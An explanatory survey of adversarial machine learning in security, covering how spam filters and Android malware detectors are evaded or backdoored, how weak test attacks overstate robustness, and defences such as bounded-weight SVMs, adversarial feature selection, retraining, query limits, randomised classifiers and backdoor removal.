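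Such curves can change which detector a defender should choose. Biggio and colleagues' 2014 paper on security evaluation compared eight spam filters on 10,000 emails, using two learning methods, each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. All eight performed about equally well on unmodified mail. The paper then simulated a spammer who knew every weight and could add or disguise a limited number of words. As that limit rose, the filters' performance fell at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best. After 30 to 50 changes, depending on the filter, every spam message passed, even at a threshold that blocked 10% of legitimate mail.

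The same paper gives an example of an impostor with a fixed target, who wants a security system to accept them as one particular person. The system combines a face scan with a fingerprint scan. At a threshold that accepts 90% of genuine users, it wrongly accepts 0.1% of impostors who don't disguise themselves. A perfect copy of the victim's face raises the impostor's chance of being accepted to 10%, and a perfect copy of the fingerprint raises it to about 70%. Perfect copies are a pessimistic assumption, but the system's 99.9% detection rate is still a bad estimate of the risk from impostors who imitate their victim, because it was measured on impostors who don't.

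A published evasion rate also depends on which samples it covers. Košťál and Jureček used several automatic tools to disguise malware, and 98.4% of the files that the older EMBER classifier had originally flagged then got past it. That figure excludes the 58% of files that the classifier had missed from the start. Across all the disguised files, 92.5% passed, because the tools had made about 3,000 previously missed files detectable. An attacker would instead have kept the original whenever it already passed, which would have got more than 99% of all the files through, provided they still worked. Košťál and Jureček didn't check whether they did.

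A budget curve still averages over samples. An attacker with one file needs to know the smallest change that gets that file past the detector, which the average doesn't show. A defender worried about one malware family should draw a separate curve for it.

### When the test attack is too weak

Nobody can check every version of a file within distance b, so testers run an attack and count how many files it gets past the detector. This gives an upper limit on D(b). If the attack is poor, the limit is far too high and the detector looks stronger than it is.

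A hardened Android malware detector called PAD-SMA had kept its accuracy above 83.45% against 15 gradient-based attacks, even with no limit on how much they could change, so each attack had succeeded less than 16.55% of the time. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) designed a stronger attack that succeeded 94.56% of the time.

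The earlier attacks were weak largely because they were designed for images, where a value can change by a small fraction, while the detector's features are either present or absent. Testers ran the attacks as usual and then rounded each feature to 0 (absent) or 1 (present). If an attack raises ten absent features to 0.4 each, rounding returns them all to 0 and leaves the sample unchanged.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi combined a well-known image attack with a better rounding method, without changing the attack itself. The attack's success rate rose from 8.25% to 36.82% against PAD-SMA and from 49.45% to 100% against an ordinary neural network. They also criticise earlier tests for stopping the attacks after a few steps and using the same settings against every detector.

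PAD-SMA holds up better than the headline figure suggests when the attacker can change only a few features. The new attack evaded it 36% of the time with fewer than ten changed features and 90% of the time with up to 50. Against four detectors that rely on a second model to spot disguised malware, fewer than ten changes were enough in over 90% of cases. The attacker knew everything about each detector and changed only feature vectors, so real apps might be harder to disguise.

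Faulty software can weaken a test just as much. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine image classifiers, giving each attack the same limit on computation. For each classifier, they combined the best result from any attack at each perturbation budget into one curve, then scored each attack by how close it came to that curve. The APGD attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Differences like this often came from details such as how many times the program restarts the search.

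Even a score of 100% would only mean that none of the other attacks did better. When the target set is small, a tester can run many attacks on every file and count a file as evading detection if any of them succeeds. A real attacker with only a few files to disguise can also run many attacks on each one.

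## Defences against attackers who need only a few misses

A defence can raise the overall detection rate without hindering an attacker who has one sample to deliver. Suppose a new spam filter misses 0.5% of spam instead of 1%. If the watch seller can still get the same message through by adding three harmless words, the improvement makes no difference to the seller. To stop this seller, the defender has to raise the minimal adversarial cost of that message or make it harder to find a version that passes.

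### Spreading the weight over many features

A linear detector is easy to evade when a few features carry most of the weight, because the attacker needs to change only those. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, limited how much weight any one feature can have. If features are either present or absent, K changes lower the score by at most K times the largest absolute weight. The team therefore added limits on the weights to the training problem of a linear support vector machine (SVM):

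minimise ½·Σ wₖ² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·g(xᵢ)), subject to lₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ uₖ for every feature k.

Here g is the score minus the threshold, yᵢ is 1 for malware and −1 for benign apps, and C sets how heavily training errors count. Adding the limits lₖ and uₖ to an ordinary SVM gives SecSVM, the hardened version of Drebin that Scano and colleagues also attacked.

The limits reduced the largest weight from about 2.5 to 0.5. An app that scores 4.9 above the threshold would need at least two changes to evade detection with the old weights and at least ten with the new ones. But the limits can also lower the scores of unmodified malware, so the real gain has to be measured. Demontis and colleagues simulated attackers who knew every weight, and set both detectors to flag 1% of benign apps. It took two changes to cut the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, and fifteen to cut SecSVM's that far. SecSVM detected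 slightly less of the unmodified malware than the ordinary SVM did.

Having to make more changes deters attackers only if each change has some downside for them. In the 2026 tests by McFadden and colleagues, attackers added pieces of benign code until the app passed or they ran out of attempts. Their best attack got 98.2% of malware past SecSVM within 20 queries, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary SVM. An attack that chose the pieces at random succeeded 54% of the time against SecSVM and 74% against the ordinary SVM. Spreading weights evenly therefore mostly hinders attackers who don't know which changes to make. SecSVM's F1 score in the first month after training was 78.7, three points lower than the ordinary SVM's.

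No choice of weights helps once a disguised app has almost the same features as a benign one. Demontis and colleagues came close to this with an attack that copied common benign features, but it required many changes.

### Choosing features that are hard to change

Defenders often shorten the list of features to save computing time, which can leave the attacker with fewer words to change. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, choose the set of features θ that maximises

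G(θ) + λ·S(θ),

where G is the accuracy on unmodified data, S is the average number of changes a malicious sample needs in order to pass, and λ sets how much S matters.

In tests on spam, filters using between 100 and 400 words chosen this way from a list of 500 caught significantly more disguised spam than filters with conventionally chosen words, and performed about the same on unmodified mail, with no significant difference. But a spammer who trained a substitute filter on only 500 emails and changed up to 20 words could still get through almost every time.

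The main drawback is computing time. To pick 100 words out of 500 one at a time, the method must compare 45,050 candidate sets. With the fivefold cross-validation that the researchers used, this means training and attacking about 225,000 filters. They point out that a defender can do this before deploying the filter.

S has the same weakness as a budget curve, because it averages over all malicious samples. A defender worried about one campaign should calculate S for that campaign alone.

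Zhang and colleagues also trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between S and how evenly the weights were spread. A defender therefore can't judge a filter's resistance only by how even its weights are. This doesn't refute the SecSVM results, which come from simulated attacks.

In a second experiment, on PDF malware, the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove them. The method then mainly selected keywords that were more common in malicious files, which an attacker can't remove. Monotonic models extend this idea by ensuring that adding content never lowers their score, so they stop any attack that only adds content, including the transplanted code. But *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) reports that an earlier monotonic detector lost significant detection performance. It also notes that other methods with a mathematical guarantee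 cover only small changes, an unrealistic limit for malware.

### Retraining on samples that evade

Instead of restricting the classifier, a defender can work out how attackers would respond to it and train on their responses. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, describe this as a game in which the defender moves first. The defender chooses the weights w, and the owner of each malicious sample x then sends the version O(w, x) that suits them best. The defender minimises

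Σ loss(x, benign) + Σ loss(O(w, x), malicious) + a penalty for large weights,

where the first sum covers the benign training samples and the second covers the malicious ones. Each malicious sample stands for a separate attacker who would rather send it unchanged.

Li and Vorobeychik can solve this game exactly for a linear classifier with a few dozen features, but for thousands of features they use retraining. The defender trains a classifier, computes every attacker's best response, adds any new versions of the malicious samples to the training data, labelled as malicious, and trains again. The process stops when no new versions appear, usually after 5 to 20 rounds. By then the training data contain every attacker's best response to the final classifier, so the training loss is an upper limit on the loss these attackers can cause. The limit doesn't hold if real attackers find better versions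 than the defender did, which can happen because the best response is often very hard to compute.

McFadden and colleagues retrained seven Android detectors for 15 rounds on samples from their own attack. They then tested the retrained detectors against that attack and an older one by Pierazzi and colleagues, giving both attacks full access to the detectors' scores.

| Detector | Evasion, new attack | Evasion, older attack | F1 before retraining | F1 after |
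|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 81.7 | 73.7 |
| SecSVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 78.7 | 60.8 |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 83.3 | 81.8 |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 14.0% | 80.9 | 79.6 |
| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 76.8 | 65.9 |
| Average | 9.9% | 16.3% | 80.4 | 74.8 |

The F1 scores are for unmodified apps in the first month of testing. Nearly all of the average loss comes from three detectors, while the random forest lost only 1.5 points and became very hard to evade. Despite the 16.3% average, the older attack still gets half of all malware past HCC, and an attacker with one file would try both attacks.

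The choice of training attack made a large difference. When the researchers retrained the detectors on samples from the older attack instead, the new attack still succeeded 62.4% of the time. The older attack always picks the change that looks best at each step, so it keeps using the same few pieces of code. Detectors trained on it learn to recognise little else.

### When the real attacker differs from the assumed one

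In the earlier spam example, the filter flags messages that score 4.0 or more, and adding three harmless words lowers a message's score from 5.1 to 3.9. If the defender expects the spammer to add at most three words, lowering the threshold to 3.9 stops this message. A spammer who adds a fourth word gets through with a score of 3.5. But a defender who prepares for ten added words has to lower the threshold to 1.1, which may block a lot of legitimate mail.

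The defender can also misjudge the attacker's costs. Removing a sales word costs this spammer 3, but swapping it for a synonym that sells almost as well might cost only 0.5. If the filter doesn't score the synonyms, two swaps lower the message's score to 3.3 for a total cost of 1. Li and Vorobeychik included such swaps in their cost function and found that they greatly increased the errors of ordinary filters.

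Li and Vorobeychik report that retraining still works reasonably well under several kinds of mistaken assumptions about the attacker, but McFadden and colleagues found an exception. When they retrained the detectors using only half of the available pieces of benign code, an attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while one with all the pieces succeeded 91.3% of the time. A targeted attacker may need only one piece of code that the defender hasn't thought of.

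Retrained detectors also need maintenance as software changes. McFadden and colleagues updated theirs every month with 400 newly labelled apps. With these updates alone, the detectors lost some of their protection, and evasion averaged 19.4% over three years. When the researchers also added disguised versions of each month's malware, evasion stayed at 0.6%, and the F1 score was almost as good as that of detectors updated without any hardening.

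The 0.6% figure is too optimistic because the attacks in this test used strategies learned before the hardening. Against such attacks, hardened detectors without updates let through only 0.1%, but they let through 9.9% when the attack could learn from the hardened detector.

Retraining also depends on correct labels. Košťál and Jureček found that correctly labelled disguised malware in the training data reduced evasion on both of their data sets. When they poisoned the data, detection of disguised malware collapsed while the F1 score stayed stable.

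### Limiting queries and feedback

A strict limit on queries is less useful than it once was. The new attack by McFadden and colleagues first learns on a practice detector which changes tend to work, so it needs few queries to the real one. It averaged 7.4 queries per sample, and 3.6 when the practice detector was of the same type as the target.

Withholding the labels altogether helps more. When disguised apps were prepared on the practice detector and submitted without further search, 43.3% passed, compared with 78.8% for attackers who could see up to 20 labels. Withholding the labels works better if the design is secret too. Without labels, 59.4% of the apps passed when the practice detector was the same type as the target, and 44.7% when it had the same features but a different design. Against DRMD, with a practice detector that differed in design, features and training period, withholding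 the labels cut the success rate from 41.1% to 4.2%. But an antivirus vendor has to tell its customers what its product has flagged, and an attacker can become a customer.

A monitor that looks for repeated, similar queries has fewer to compare when the search is short. Eykholt and colleagues tested one that caught 76 of 100 searches, which averaged about 63 queries each. If every query had carried the same risk of detection, the monitor would have caught a seven-query search only about 15% of the time. This is a rough estimate from an experiment with images, but it suggests that monitors designed for long searches will miss many short ones.

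Some attackers can copy a classifier without probing it. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if a defender can learn a type of classifier efficiently, an attacker who sees enough ordinary inputs with the classifier's labels can copy it just as efficiently. The copy is accurate on average but may still be wrong about the one sample the attacker cares about.

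### Choosing a classifier at random

Vorobeychik and Li then asked whether a defender can spoil the copy by switching between two classifiers at random. The worse classifier has an error rate ε₁, the better one has ε₂, and they disagree on a share Δ of inputs. If the defender uses the worse one with probability p, the attacker's best copy gives the wrong label with probability Δ·min(p, 1 − p). The defender maximises

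β·Δ·min(p, 1 − p) − (1 − β)·(p·ε₁ + (1 − p)·ε₂),

where β is the importance of misleading the attacker compared with being accurate. As p rises from 0 to ½, this expression changes at a constant rate, and above ½ it can only get worse. The best choice is therefore p = ½ if β·Δ is greater than (1 − β)·(ε₁ − ε₂), and p = 0 if it is smaller. Apart from ties, there is never a reason to favour the better classifier slightly.

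Suppose two classifiers have error rates of 6% and 4% and disagree on 8% of inputs. The defender should choose between them by tossing a fair coin whenever β is above 0.2. This raises the defender's error rate from 4% to 5% and gives the attacker's copy an error rate of 4%.

The same pattern appeared when Vorobeychik and Li added attacks on the classifiers to the model. Uniform randomisation was best against targeted attacks, while not randomising was usually best against indiscriminate ones. Under uniform randomisation, a sample tailored to one classifier has a 50% chance of being checked by the other. If an attack works equally well on both, using the worse classifier only adds errors.

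Randomising has two weaknesses against an attacker with a single sample. First, accurate classifiers rarely disagree, and in experiments with email the benefit of randomising shrank as the defender's training data grew. Second, the formula leaves out repeated attempts. If a file passes one of the two classifiers and the defender picks between them with equal probability for each submission, four submissions give the attacker a 94% chance of getting it through at least once.

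### Removing backdoors

Poisoning calls for different defences, because the attacker has changed the classifier and not just the sample. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, screen the training data before training the final classifier. In clean-label backdoor attacks on security data, the poisoned samples are among those labelled benign, and an effective trigger usually needs features that matter to the classifier. The method therefore groups samples by those features, scores the groups repeatedly and isolates the suspicious ones.

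This defence reduced the success of attacks by up to 90%, even when 5% of the data was poisoned, and kept false positives low. It works with any type of classifier and doesn't need data known to be clean, which is expensive to obtain because experts have to check it. An earlier method, which makes a neural network forget and then relearn its task, needed a lot of clean data. Even with clean data equal to 5% of the training set, it only reduced the attack's success rate on a botnet traffic detector from about 65% to 30%.

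Severi and colleagues tested their screening on triggers that work in any malicious input. A backdoor for one malware family could be harder to find this way, because its trigger only has to complete a pattern in that family and may use features that matter little elsewhere. Such a backdoor can also work with about 100 poisoned apps, which may be too few to form a noticeable group.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, tested a defence against *Jigsaw Puzzle*, a backdoor attack designed to get only one malware family past the detector. Their method repairs a neural network after training. It trains a new network on clean data to imitate the suspect network's internal activity, and records which of the new network's weights change most during training. It then adds noise to the suspect network and retrains it on the clean data, reversing the updates to the corresponding weights in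 every other round.

The table shows the results for Kuguo, the largest family in the data. The backdoored networks were about 98.5% accurate. The extra training in the last two columns was meant to recover lost accuracy.

| Poison in training data | Protected malware that passed | After repair | Accuracy after repair | Passed after extra training | Accuracy after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
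| 0.5% | 82.9% | 3.8% | 96.8% | 5.7% | 98.2% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 13.3% | 96.9% | 8.3% | 97.7% |
| 2% | 99.5% | 4.7% | 96.6% | 0.2% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 99.7% | 0.9% | 96.9% | 0.03% | 97.6% |

Yang and colleagues had found the one-family backdoor much harder to detect than a universal one, but this method removed it more easily. Between 15% and 18% of the universal backdoor survived. The defender can use the method without first detecting a backdoor, and just under 1,000 clean samples can be enough.

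Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to benign apps that the repaired network flags. About 90% of the apps are benign, so a fall of 1.8 points means wrongly flagging roughly another 2% of them, which is too many for most antivirus products. With 0.5% poison, the extra training cut this share to about 0.4%.

It is also unclear how well the repair would work for a small family. Kuguo has 2,845 samples, and the test used at least five times as much poison as *Jigsaw Puzzle* originally needed. The other repair methods Nguyen and colleagues tried did worse with less poison, sometimes much worse. One method let through 0.01% of the protected malware at 2% poison but 81% at 0.5%.

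### Several checks, and links between samples

If a sample has to pass two detectors, its minimal adversarial cost is at least the higher of its minimal costs against each one. It can be much higher if a change that evades one detector triggers the other. For example, an attacker can encrypt malicious code to hide it from a scanner, but the app then needs routines to load that code at runtime. Demontis and colleagues suggest treating such routines as a reason to run the app and watch what it does. The second detector adds no protection if the same change evades both, and attackers can also disguise a program's behaviour, as the *Tarallo* attack showed.

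Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of benign apps will together flag up to 0.2% if either can block an app. Running every app is slow, so a defender might run only those with suspicious traces. If 2% of 100,000 new apps a day had such traces, the defender would run 2,000 a day. Blocking these apps outright would be a mistake, because honest developers also protect their code from copying with tools that leave these traces.

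A defender can also group samples that seem to come from the same source, so that one detection exposes the others. Suppose an attacker has 40 disguised files, each with an independent 95% chance of passing. The detector will miss 38 of them on average, but the chance that it misses all 40 is only 13%. If the defender can link the files, one alert is enough to find the rest, although some may already have done damage.

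An attacker with a single malicious file produces multiple versions of it while searching for one that passes the detector. The failed versions closely resemble the one that gets through, so a defender who keeps flagged files and compares new ones with them may still recognise it. The attacker can make this harder by submitting from different accounts and changing more of the file between attempts.

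These arguments rest on arithmetic, and the benefit in practice depends on how reliably the defender can link files. Transplanted code is a particular problem because it makes malware resemble the benign app it was taken from. Blocking everything similar to a flagged file could block that app too, so someone would have to check the groups by hand.
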